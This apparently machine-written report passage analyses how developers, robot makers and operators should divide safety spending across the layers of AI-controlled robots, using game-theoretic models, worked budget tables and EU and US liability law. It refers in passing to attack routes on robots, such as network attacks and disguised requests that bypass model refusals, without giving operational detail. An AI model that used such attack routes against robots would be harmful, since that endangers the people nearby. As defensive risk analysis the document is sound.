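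Spending on one location therefore makes an attack on the others more likely, and a location can even be too secure. Suppose someone wants to disrupt a warehouse robot and does not care how. False alarms work 40% of the time and cause 1 unit of harm, while network attacks work 30% of the time and cause 10. The attacker uses false alarms because they work more often, so the expected harm is 0.4. If the developer halves the success rate of false alarms to 20%, the attacker switches to network attacks and the expected harm rises to 3. The developer should secure the network first, even if the protection against false alarms is free.

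Bier assumes that attackers see the defences perfectly. This is fairly realistic for a robot that anyone can buy and take apart, but less so for the maker's servers. Bier's model also leaves out hackers who prefer well-defended systems because they enjoy the challenge.

Attackers can also try harder instead of going elsewhere. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, an attack succeeds with probability a / (10(a + d + c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending and c is the target's inherent security. If c is 1 and success is worth 100 units of effort, the attacker does best with an effort of 2.16 when the defender spends nothing, and 2.5 when the defender spends 1.5. That spending cuts the success rate from 6.8% to 5.0%, but would have cut it to 4.6% if the attacker's effort had stayed the same. If the defender spends 9, the attacker gives up. A developer that assumes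 constant effort may therefore overestimate the benefit of a small improvement and underestimate the benefit of a large one.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, consider an attacker who needs to defeat only one of several networks. In a "best-shot" network, the attacker must win at every target, much as an attacker on a robot must get past every safeguard on a route. Both sides commit their forces without seeing the other's choice, and the larger force wins at each target. If the defender's stake is large enough compared with the attacker's, the probability of an attack on a best-shot network with n targets is:

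attacker's value of success ÷ (n × defender's value of success)

Suppose the defender values success twice as highly as the attacker does. The attacker then attacks the network with two targets with probability 1/4, the network with three targets with probability 1/6, and neither with probability 7/12. It never attacks both at once.

The model fits robots only loosely. Kovenock and Roberson's networks have no targets in common, whereas a robot's physical limits protect several routes. Their defender also varies its forces at random so that attackers cannot predict them, but a manufacturer cannot easily rearrange the safeguards on robots it has sold. The model is still a reason to expect that, other things being equal, attackers will prefer routes with fewer safeguards.

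### Splitting a budget of 6

Suppose the developer can halve each safeguard's miss rate once, at the following invented costs, and has 6 units of money.

| Safeguard | Miss rate now | Miss rate after upgrade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Plan check | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Authentication | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Physical limits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |

Each year there are 10 attacks and 1,000 ordinary but dangerous requests, such as one to pour hot water near someone's hand. The ordinary requests face the same safeguards as harmful ones, with the same miss rates. Without any upgrades, they cause 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 accidents a year. If attackers always take the best route, they use the network and succeed 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 times a year.

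The budget covers four pairs of upgrades. Every cheaper choice leaves enough money to add something useful.

| Upgrades | Cost | Accidents | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and plan check | 6 | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Physical limits and authentication | 6 | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 15 | 10 × 0.45 × 0.25 = 1.125 |
| Model and authentication | 5 | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 | 10 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 2.25 |
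| Plan check and authentication | 3 | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 15 | 10 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 2.25 |

The network remains the attackers' best route in every row. Upgrading physical limits and authentication leaves as many accidents as either of the last two pairs and half as many successful attacks. The real choice is therefore between this pair and the model with the plan check. Physical limits and authentication are better if:

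15 + 1.125w < 7.5 + 4.5w

7.5 < 3.375w

w > 2.2

The best split therefore depends on whether a successful attack does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as an accident. An attack that aims the arm at someone's face could easily exceed that, while one meant only to stop the robot probably would not. The number of attacks matters just as much. For N attacks a year, physical limits and authentication are the better choice when N × w > 22.2, so 100 attacks that each did a quarter as much harm as an accident would also justify choosing them.

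The physical limits are expensive but reduce both kinds of harm. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) studies a similar choice between protecting individual targets and paying for protection that covers all of them.

### When only some attackers can switch

Now suppose that attackers cannot switch, and that 8 of the 10 attacks come as harmful requests and 2 through the network. The accidents stay the same, but the successful attacks become:

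- Model and plan check: 8 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.06 + 0.9 = 0.96
- Physical limits and authentication: 8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345

The second pair now prevents only 0.615 more attacks than the first, so it is better only if w is greater than 7.5 / 0.615, or about 12.2.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models an attacker who adapts to the defences with probability q and otherwise follows a fixed pattern. If a share s of the eight attackers who use requests against the robot can similarly adapt by switching to the network, the second pair prevents 0.615 + 2.76s more attacks than the first.

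| Share of the eight who can switch | Physical limits and authentication are better if w exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 25% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

The threshold falls quickly at first, because each attacker who switches from requests to the network becomes much more likely to succeed. If an attack is five times as harmful as an accident, physical limits and authentication are the better choice once about a third of the eight attackers can switch. Shan and Zhuang found a similar pattern with data on US cities. Wrongly assuming that an attacker could adapt was generally safer than wrongly assuming that the attacker could not, even when the probability that the attacker could not adapt was well above half.

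A developer can also estimate the value of finding out how many of the eight can switch. Suppose w is 5 and the developer thinks it equally likely that all eight can switch or that none can. The harm is then as follows:

| Upgrades | All can switch | None can switch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and plan check | 30 | 12.3 | 21.2 |
| Physical limits and authentication | 20.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |

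Without more information, it should choose physical limits and authentication. If a perfect test showed which case applied, it could choose the better pair each time, for an average of 16.5. Testing would therefore prevent at most about 2.2 more accidents a year on average. Knowing this limit helps in deciding whether to hire dozens of testers for 40 hours each.

Developers without such a test can use adversarial risk analysis, which *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) develops. The defender models the attacker's decision to forecast what the attacker will do, then chooses the action with the best expected result. The forecast can allow for attackers who aren't perfectly rational, but it depends on the defender's judgement about what attackers want and know.

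Some attackers may also give up. Bier adds an opportunity cost K to the model, so an attack happens only if aᵢpᵢ exceeds K. Suppose attackers lose interest when their best route works less than 15% of the time. Upgrading physical limits and authentication cuts the success rate of network attacks to 11.25%, which would end the attacks and lower the threshold for w from 2.2 to 1.7.

### How large the budget should be

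Whether 6 units is the right amount to spend is a separate question. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculate how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, S(z, v) the chance after the firm spends z, and L the loss from a success multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm's net benefit is:

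(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For example, suppose the expected loss vL is $400,000 and spending z divides it by 1 + z/100,000. The first dollar saves about $4. After the firm has spent $100,000, the expected loss has halved and another dollar saves only $1, so the firm should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss.

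For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended this result to many more functions. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs functions that meet all the original conditions and justify spending close to 50%. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to almost 100%. High spending can make sense when a finite sum removes nearly all the risk, because stopping halfway would leave much of the expected loss in place.

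The developer needs monetary values to apply this reasoning to the robot example. Suppose an accident costs $10,000, a successful attack costs $50,000 and each budget unit is $20,000. If attackers take the best route, the expected loss without upgrades is 30 × $10,000 + 4.5 × $50,000 = $525,000. The best option is to spend 8 units, or $160,000, on upgrading the plan check, authentication and physical limits. This leaves 7.5 accidents and 1.125 successful attacks, which match the lowest figures in the earlier table of pairs. Improving the model as well would cost $80,000 and prevent only $37,500 of harm. The best budget is therefore about 30% of the expected loss without upgrades. Two more units would also spare the developer a difficult choice between putting accidents or attacks first.

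The 37% limit is a weak guide for robots. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat whose frequency the firm cannot change, spending without fixed costs, and a firm that cares only about average losses. They exclude catastrophic losses and do not model several assets that share a risk. Robots can kill people, and one flaw can affect thousands of robots. The formula also counts only the firm's own losses, so it omits injuries that somebody else pays for.

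### Changing the assumptions

If the planning model and the plan check share weaknesses, the choice of upgrades can reverse. Suppose the plan check misses 80% of the dangerous requests that the planning model has missed, so the robot starts with 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 80 accidents a year. Suppose also that upgrading the plan check helps only with requests that the model would have caught anyway. Upgrading the model and the plan check then leaves 40 accidents a year, the same number as upgrading physical limits and authentication. The second pair also leaves fewer successful attacks, so it is better no matter how harmful an attack is.

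The developer might do better to spend the same 2 units on a plan check of a different design, which misses only 30% of what the model misses. Combining this check with a better model leaves 15 accidents, while combining it with better authentication leaves 30 accidents and 2.25 successful attacks. With this option available, physical limits and authentication are the best pair only if an attack is about nine times as harmful as an accident.

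The marginal rule can lead to a poor combination of upgrades when purchases are large and all-or-nothing. If w is 5, the harm that each upgrade initially removes per unit of cost is 11.25 for authentication, 7.5 for the plan check, 5.25 for physical limits and 3.75 for the model. A developer who follows the rule buys authentication and then the plan check. The remaining 3 units are not enough for another upgrade, and the harm is 15 + 5 × 2.25 = 26.25. Buying authentication and physical limits instead would have reduced the harm to 20.6. When purchases are large compared with the budget, the developer should compare whole combinations. Even 20 possible upgrades make only about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

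A legal minimum can have a large effect on the best split and the resulting harm. Suppose w is 1, so the model and plan check are the best pair, with a total harm of 7.5 + 4.5 = 12. If a new law requires the authentication upgrade, which costs only 1 unit, the developer can no longer afford both the model and the plan check. Its best remaining option is physical limits and authentication, with a harm of 16.1. If it raises the budget to 7, it can buy authentication as well as the model and plan check, which reduces the harm to 9.75. A developer that has to meet even a small legal requirement from a fixed safety budget should therefore recalculate the whole split.

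Minimum shares can also send money to places with little risk. Bier describes a US formula for counter-terrorism grants that guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, whatever its size or risk. A company that gives each of its safety teams a fixed share of the budget may make the same mistake.

Upgrades can also make the robot less useful. Suppose that a year of extra refusals by the improved model hurts the owner as much as 3 accidents, and that a year of slower work under tighter physical limits hurts as much as 9. The other two upgrades don't reduce the robot's usefulness.

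| Upgrades | Harm plus lost usefulness |
|---|---|
| Model and plan check | 10.5 + 4.5w |
| Physical limits and authentication | 24 + 1.125w |
| Plan check and authentication | 15 + 2.25w |

The plan check and authentication are now the best pair whenever w is between 2 and 8. They cost only 3 units, so the developer does better by leaving half the budget unspent.

An attack does more harm when the flaw it uses affects a whole fleet. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous requests and 10 attacks are totals for a fleet, and that a successful network attack does as much harm to each robot it reaches as one accident. If attackers can switch, physical limits and authentication become the better pair when a network attack reaches at least three robots. If attackers cannot switch, and only network attacks spread, the attack must reach at least 12 robots before that pair is better. The Eiliko and DJI flaws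 each reached thousands of robots.

The developer can also reduce the number of robots that one attack reaches, for instance by giving each robot its own credentials. If harm is proportional to that number, cutting it from 1,000 to 10 prevents as much expected harm as making network attacks succeed a hundred times less often. It also makes a ruinous loss less likely, a benefit that expected harm does not measure. A company might survive a thousand accidents spread over ten years but go bankrupt if they all happened in one night.

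### Where the calculation goes wrong

Counting types of attack instead of harm is an easy mistake, because researchers publish lists of attacks but rarely figures for harm. Failure-First, a project that catalogues attacks on AI-controlled robots, calculates a "mismatch index", the share of attack families that the best-funded layer does not address. The project reports an index of 0.54, although its own count of 10 addressed families out of 24 gives 0.58. The index gives every family equal weight, regardless of how many people it injures, and relies on the project's guess that 90% of safety effort goes to the model, 8% to infrastructure and 2% to physical safeguards.

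In the robot example, if an attack is as harmful as an accident, accidents cause 30 of the 34.5 units of harm, or 87%. A developer who lists nine ways to attack the network and one kind of accident might still give accidents only a tenth of the budget.

The best way to divide a budget depends on how much harm each extra dollar would prevent, so it need not match how the expected harm is divided. According to figures that Shan and Zhuang compiled for 47 US urban areas, New York accounted for about 52% of expected property losses from terrorism but received only 7% of the money from a 2004 security grant programme. The gap is a good reason to question the allocation, but it does not prove that New York should have received 52%, because some of that money might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Gordon and Loeb make a similar point about very vulnerable information, which can be so expensive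 to protect that a firm should spend the money on something less exposed.

Developers can also go wrong by treating laboratory success rates as frequencies. In the example robot, ordinary requests cause 30 accidents a year and network attacks succeed only 4.5 times a year, even though the success rate of network attacks is 15 times the accident rate of ordinary requests. Likewise, GPT-4o and its safeguard missed 93% of disguised requests, but that figure does not show how often people will send them.

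Developers may also fund whatever is easiest to measure. Refusal tests produce precise percentages for dozens of models, while few tests show how often a physical limit would prevent an injury. Suppose w is 5 and the developer is sure that the model and plan-check upgrades each halve the miss rate, but knows only that the physical upgrade will leave between 30% and 70% of current misses, with an average of 50%. The physical upgrade and authentication together leave between 12.4 and 28.9 units of harm. The model and plan-check upgrades together leave 30, which is more than the other pair leaves even in its worst case.

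The closest alternative is the cheaper pair, plan check and authentication, which leaves 26.25. Physical limits and authentication do better as long as the physical upgrade leaves less than 64% of the current misses. A rough test could often establish that, so the developer would not need the exact figure.

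## Dividing responsibility when different firms build the layers

In the calculations so far, a single owner pays for every layer. For many robots, however, the model developer, the maintainers of the messaging software, the robot maker and an operator such as a care home each decide how much to spend on safety.

For these firms, a safe robot is a public good, because all of them benefit from fewer accidents, whoever pays to prevent them. If the model developer spends another million dollars on refusal training, the robot maker faces fewer claims and the care home has fewer injured residents. A developer that counts only its own benefit will therefore spend too little. It may even free-ride, contributing little because it expects others to supply the safety.

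### What each firm would choose alone

In Varian's model, firm i receives a benefit vᵢ if the robot works safely and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. Its expected payoff is:

vᵢ × P(F) − cᵢ × xᵢ

An equilibrium is a set of effort levels at which no firm gains by changing only its own. A firm whose effort raises F keeps adding effort until vᵢ × P′(F) = cᵢ.

Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), each firm pays 1 per unit of its own effort, and a safe robot is worth 2 to the model developer and 10 to the robot maker. The condition becomes v × e^(−F) = 1, so a firm acting alone stops at F = ln v, where reliability is 1 − 1/v. The developer would stop at 0.69 units, with a reliability of 0.50, and the maker at 2.30 units, with a reliability of 0.90.

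Under total effort, the maker supplies all the effort. If the developer supplied 0.69 units, the maker would add 1.61 to reach 2.30. That would give the developer more reliability than it would choose to provide itself, so it would cut back, and the maker would fill the gap until the developer contributed nothing. Reliability would be 0.90. If the two firms maximised their joint payoff, they would stop adding effort when 12 × e^(−F) = 1, for a reliability of 0.917. The loss from acting separately is small because the maker already has most of the benefit. If each firm valued safety at 6, acting separately would give a reliability of only 0.833.

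Under weakest link, a firm gains nothing by exceeding the other's effort. Any common effort level from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium, and the best of these gives a reliability of 0.50. The joint optimum satisfies 12 × e^(−F) = 2, which gives a reliability of 0.833. The maker's larger stake doesn't help, because no amount of work on the robot's body makes up for the weak model. Adding a software maintainer with a benefit of only 1.25 would lower the reliability of the best equilibrium to 0.20, against 0.774 at the joint optimum.

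Best shot, where only the largest effort counts, can have more than one equilibrium. Varian treats it as equivalent to total effort, which is right for the numbers above, where the maker does everything and reliability is 0.90. But if the maker's benefit is 4 instead of 10 and the developer supplies 0.69 units, the maker can rely on them for a payoff of 4 × 0.50 = 2. Its best alternative is to supply all 1.39 units itself, for a payoff of 4 × 0.75 − 1.39 = 1.61, so it does nothing and reliability stays at 0.50. In a second equilibrium, the maker does the work, the developer does nothing, and reliability is 0.75. Either can persist if both firms expect it. With these costs, the worse equilibrium exists whenever the maker's benefit is between 2 and about 5.4.

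If different firms' safeguards on a real robot protect the same route to harm, the firms are in the total-effort case. If the safeguards protect different routes and attackers can choose which route to use, the firms are closer to the weakest-link case.

### Who chooses first

The firms that build a robot's layers rarely choose their safety effort at the same time. The developer usually releases a model, and the maker tests it before deciding what else the robot needs. Under total effort, where reliability depends on the sum of the firms' efforts, the first firm can do nothing and leave the work to the second. Varian shows that reliability is no higher when the firms choose in turn than when they choose at the same time. If they do choose in turn, reliability is highest when the firm with the lower ratio of benefit to cost goes first.

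The order in which the firms act makes no difference with benefits of 2 and 10, but it does with benefits of 2 and 4. If the developer goes first, it contributes nothing and the maker raises reliability to 0.75. If the maker goes first, it contributes nothing and the developer raises reliability only to 0.50. The usual order for robots, with the developer first, is therefore safer, provided the maker has more at stake. But software updates can reverse that order. A maker has in effect gone first if it skimps on hardware because it expects the developer to improve the model later.

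In the weakest-link case, it helps if the firms choose one after the other. The first firm knows that the second will match it up to the second firm's own limit, so the two reach 0.50 and avoid the lower equilibria.

### Fines, compensation and due care

Now suppose that each unit of effort costs the developer 0.5, half what it costs the maker. The developer should do all the work, for a reliability of 0.958. But if each firm chooses its own effort, the maker does all the work, because its ratio of benefit to cost is 10 and the developer's is 4. Reliability then reaches only 0.90, at twice the cost per unit of effort.

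Varian's remedy is to fine the firm that can prevent failures most cheaply, by an amount equal to the other firm's loss. With firm 1 as the developer, its payoff becomes:

v₁ × P(F) − v₂ × (1 − P(F)) − c₁ × x₁

The developer now stops where (v₁ + v₂) × P′(F) = c₁, which is the condition for the joint optimum. The paper has a plus sign before the fine, and again in the corresponding formula for negligence. A plus would reward the firm for failures, and Varian's results require a minus.

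The fine can also go to the maker as compensation. The maker then receives 10 whether or not the robot works, so it spends nothing on safety. That does no harm under total effort, because the developer should be doing all the work anyway. Under weakest link, the maker's lack of effort would reduce reliability to zero.

A weakest-link system therefore needs a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less than due care. With both costs back at 1, a court would set due care at the joint optimum of 1.79 units. If the maker meets this standard and the developer falls short, another unit of the developer's effort is worth 12 × e^(−x). That value is more than 2 at any effort below the standard, and the unit costs only 1, so the developer raises its effort to 1.79 and reliability reaches 0.833. Less reliable equilibria remain possible, but Varian expects firms to use the legal standard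 to decide which one to aim for.

A negligence rule also works under total effort, but the court has to know how much care each firm should have taken and how much it took. Strict liability, which applies regardless of care, requires only evidence of the failure and its cause. Engineers can point to an accepted performance level for a stop circuit but not for refusal training.

### When the injured person is a third party

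The person a robot injures usually has no part in building it. Suppose a failure also costs a care-home resident 8, and effort again costs each firm 1. The table shows how reliability depends on which firms have to compensate the resident. For the weakest-link case, it uses the best equilibrium.

| Who pays the resident | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Robot maker | 0.944 | 0.50 |
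| Each firm pays half | 0.929 | 0.833 |
| Model developer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Joint optimum, counting the resident | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under total effort, making the maker pay everything works best, since it already has the largest stake and does the safety work. Splitting the payment between the firms weakens that incentive. Under weakest link, charging the maker achieves nothing, because the developer's low effort sets the limit. Making the developer pay gives both firms a stake of 10 and happens to produce the joint optimum. A law that makes robot makers liable for everything may therefore work well against accidents that either firm could prevent, but poorly against attackers who look for the weaker firm.

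### Insuring instead of protecting

Firms can also reduce their own losses without making the robot safer. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds this choice to Varian's model. Each player can buy protection, which makes attacks on everyone less likely to succeed, or self-insurance, which reduces only that player's own loss. The paper's example of self-insurance is a data backup. Similarly, a care home could keep enough staff to do the robot's work by hand.

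Four firms might each expect to lose 3 from attacks, with full protection costing each firm 1 and full self-insurance costing 2. Under total effort, one firm's protection removes only a quarter of each firm's loss. A firm protecting alone would pay 1 to save itself 0.75, so it doesn't protect. All four insure instead, at a cost of 2 each, although protecting together would cost 1 each and prevent the attacks from succeeding. With N firms, a firm acting alone protects only if its expected loss is more than N times the cost of protection, so adding firms makes protection less likely.

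Under weakest link, the same four firms keep up their protection only if their shared level is above half of full protection. Below that, insurance is cheaper for each of them. Grossklags and colleagues argue that in a large group, even a rumour that one member will stop protecting can make everyone switch to insurance. They conclude that best shot has no equilibrium with protection, because players would keep alternating between protecting and free-riding. They overlook a stable case in which one firm protects fully and the others do nothing. The protecting firm pays 1 to avoid a loss of 3, and the others have no reason to add protection.

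Another of their games describes competing robot makers better than partners building one robot. In it, an attacker hits only the least protected target, so each player wants to be slightly safer than the rest, and together they usually spend more than is efficient. A maker may therefore neglect a safeguard it shares with partners but overspend on looking safer than its competitors.

These players are identical, choose at the same time and cannot pay one another, so the results are a poor guide to how much a particular robot maker will spend. The results do explain why a firm with good insurance may resist paying for shared protection.

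### Extra checks can encourage shirking

A second check can make a system less reliable if the people responsible for each check rely on the other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models n people who independently look for the same error and all face a penalty if everyone misses it. As n grows, each person puts in less effort. Overall reliability still improves if people soon stop relaxing, which happens when each 1% rise in a person's miss rate reduces the benefit of relaxing further by more than 1%.

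Let π be the share of errors that one monitor misses. If the cost of monitoring is proportional to −ln π, the two effects cancel and extra monitors make no difference. This matches the total-effort example above, where effort has a constant cost per unit. If the cost is instead −ln π + 10(1 − π) and the expected penalty for a missed error is 20, one monitor would miss 10% of errors. In the equilibrium where two monitors behave alike, each would miss 59%, and together they would miss 34%.

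Firms can become less careful when they know that another firm's safeguard is in place. A model developer, for example, may put less effort into refusals once it knows that the robot's maker has installed a guardrail. The maker therefore has another reason to retest each new version of the model without the guardrail.

### Safety rules for model developers and specialists

Another group of models represents the AI industry more directly. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) study a general developer and a specialist who first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then builds a model for the specialist to adapt. They find that the specialist may contribute further work, free-ride by selling the model as it is, or stay out of the market. A robot maker that installs a purchased model without further safety training is free-riding in this sense.

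*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds legal minimums for safety. In a simple version of its model, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms that share revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Safety from general developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
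|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule for the specialist reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 in any case, so it earns slightly more by doing nothing. With these numbers, any minimum from just above 0.375 to just below 0.50 has this effect. A minimum above the level the firms would have reached without a rule cannot reduce safety if the product still reaches the market.

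Rules that set a minimum level of safety effort for both firms can raise safety and leave both better off. Without them, the firms could promise each other extra effort, but the specialist moves last and would gain by doing slightly less than it promised. The legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, and collecting more data for safety training makes accidents rarer. When the developer invests more, the firms invest less, but total investment doesn't fall. A legal minimum for either side therefore never reduces the total. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function and less detailed treatment of competition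 and bargaining.

In Tsoy's model, the developer can still underinvest in safety. Customers would together pay for more safety work because it benefits all of them, but each negotiates a fee separately and the developer doesn't capture the full value. Competition generally leads the customers themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer invests more when customers pay for a subscription than when they pay by use. Robot makers might therefore get safer models by negotiating jointly or paying a fixed fee, although competition law may limit joint negotiation.

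Neither model uses data from real firms or robots. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main version assumes that the developer is not liable for accidents. Regulators could check whether a rule might backfire, particularly when it applies only to robot makers and requires less than they already do.

### What contracts can fix

Firms that build a robot together can bargain, which Varian's model leaves out. In the weakest-link example, raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.833 costs the developer 0.43 and gains the maker 2.23. The developer would lose money overall at the higher level and might prefer not to supply the model. But if the maker paid it 1 for the improvement, both would be better off, and no court or regulator would need to get involved.

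It is hard for each firm to verify that the other does what it agreed to do. A robot maker cannot see how carefully a developer trained the model, and the developer does not know whether the maker switched on the security features in ROS 2. They can, however, measure some results. The maker could require a maximum miss rate on requests that the developer has not seen, a new test for each version, and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails. A small maker buying access on standard terms will rarely have the bargaining power to get all this.

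A contract between the firms also does not protect a resident who never signed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such contracts divide losses between the model's provider and the firm using it, but do not include the person harmed. It adds that a human supervisor who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. A robot maker that downloads free software such as ROS 2 also has no supplier to negotiate with, and the main ROS 2 licence provides the code without a warranty.

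A firm that builds both the model and the robot avoids much of this bargaining. It still has to get its own teams to cooperate, but one budget holder can weigh the benefits to both.

### Who is responsible under European law

European law puts most of the preventive duties on the robot maker. The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026. Its dates for the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive are the ones legislators adopted in 2024.

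| Rule | Dates | Firm mainly responsible | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Robot maker, and any firm selling a safety component separately | Physical layer, safety software |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Due in the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 | Robot maker, or maker of the AI safety component | Model, AI-based checks |
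| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 | Maker of the connected product | Middleware |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Robot maker and makers of defective components, including software | All three |

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, requires makers to protect safety-critical hardware, software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself, the maker must also log safety-relevant decisions and make sure people can still intervene.

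A robot maker keeps these duties even if someone else installs the software, because under the European Union's definitions a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application is still machinery. Software can also be a safety component, but only if it serves a safety function and the machine could run without it. A firm that sells a guardrail separately may therefore have duties under the regulation, while the firm that sells the model moving the arm may have none. If an operator later installs a different model that creates new hazards the maker did not plan for, the operator may take on the maker's duties.

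IBF Solutions reports that industry associations asked to delay the stricter approval procedures for self-evolving AI that performs safety functions. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, did not include a delay.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act applies to robots by removing machinery from the Act's direct rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a robot maker should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

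Two European trade-union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. But the same regulation also postponed the direct rules for high-risk AI in other products to August 2028, so moving machinery out of those rules did not by itself create the delay.

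Cooperation between firms may be the more lasting problem. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will provide. The Commission does not have to carry this article over to machinery. A robot maker may therefore be responsible for a model's behaviour without a specific legal right to the developer's help. This resembles the case in which Laufer and colleagues found that rules that apply only to specialists can backfire.

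Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, including giving documentation to firms that build on their models. However, a VLA model trained only to control robots may not count as general-purpose, and requiring documentation does not set a minimum level of safety.

The Cyber Resilience Act works more like a standard of due care for the middleware. It requires makers of connected products to check the outside components they use, including free software, and to fix security flaws throughout a support period. They must also give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. Organisations that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties. The Act suits the weakest-link case fairly well, since it doesn't let a robot maker ignore the messaging software just because someone else wrote it.

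The Product Liability Directive is the main rule that can make a model developer pay an injured person. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the developer of a defective component liable alongside the robot maker. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. A component's developer has a defence if the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions caused the defect. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so the robot maker that uses it bears its risks.

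*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that product-liability rules are hard to apply to model developers. The new directive's wording makes this less true, but proof may still be hard because a lawyer would have to show that the injury came from a defect in the model and not from the camera, the plan check or the brake. The directive helps by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, presume a defect. It decides who must compensate the resident, but the firms' incentives also depend on how they split the compensation among themselves afterwards, as the reliability table for the injured resident shows.

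### Liability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent set of federal rules for AI-controlled robots, so liability depends largely on state law. An injured person can usually sue the seller of a defective product. A component supplier can also be liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into the product and that work caused the defect. The law is less settled on whether an AI model supplied as an online service counts as a product. An injured worker normally claims workers' compensation from the employer and can sue only outside firms, such as the robot maker.

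American product liability also generally limits a maker's responsibility for misuse or later modifications that it could not reasonably have foreseen, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains. This limit is difficult to apply to robots that accept open-ended instructions. Published attacks make it hard for a developer to argue that a disguised request was unforeseeable. Responsibility is even harder to assign when someone installs a new model on an old robot. *Embodied AI* (2025) asks whether the original manufacturer would still be at fault, and recommends that policymakers name a responsible organisation in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars.

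Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin School, says product-liability, warranty and consumer-protection laws remain untested on whether the user, the robot's manufacturer or the model developer should pay. Until courts decide such cases, a robot maker has to budget for the possibility of paying for failures in all three layers.

### What model developers' terms say

Some model developers use their terms to keep their models out of dangerous robots. Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses of Gemini Robotics ER 2, including healthcare. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama 3 models prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including operating heavy machinery. These prohibitions can help the developer in a dispute with a robot maker that ignored them, but they don't make the model safer.

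A robot maker should therefore read the terms before comparing miss rates. If a care-home robot counts as safety-critical healthcare, its maker cannot use Gemini Robotics ER 2 without breaking the terms, however well the model performs. If the maker uses it anyway and the robot scalds a resident, the maker will probably find it harder to recover any of the compensation from Google DeepMind. In Europe, the resident could still claim against both companies, because the resident never agreed to the terms.
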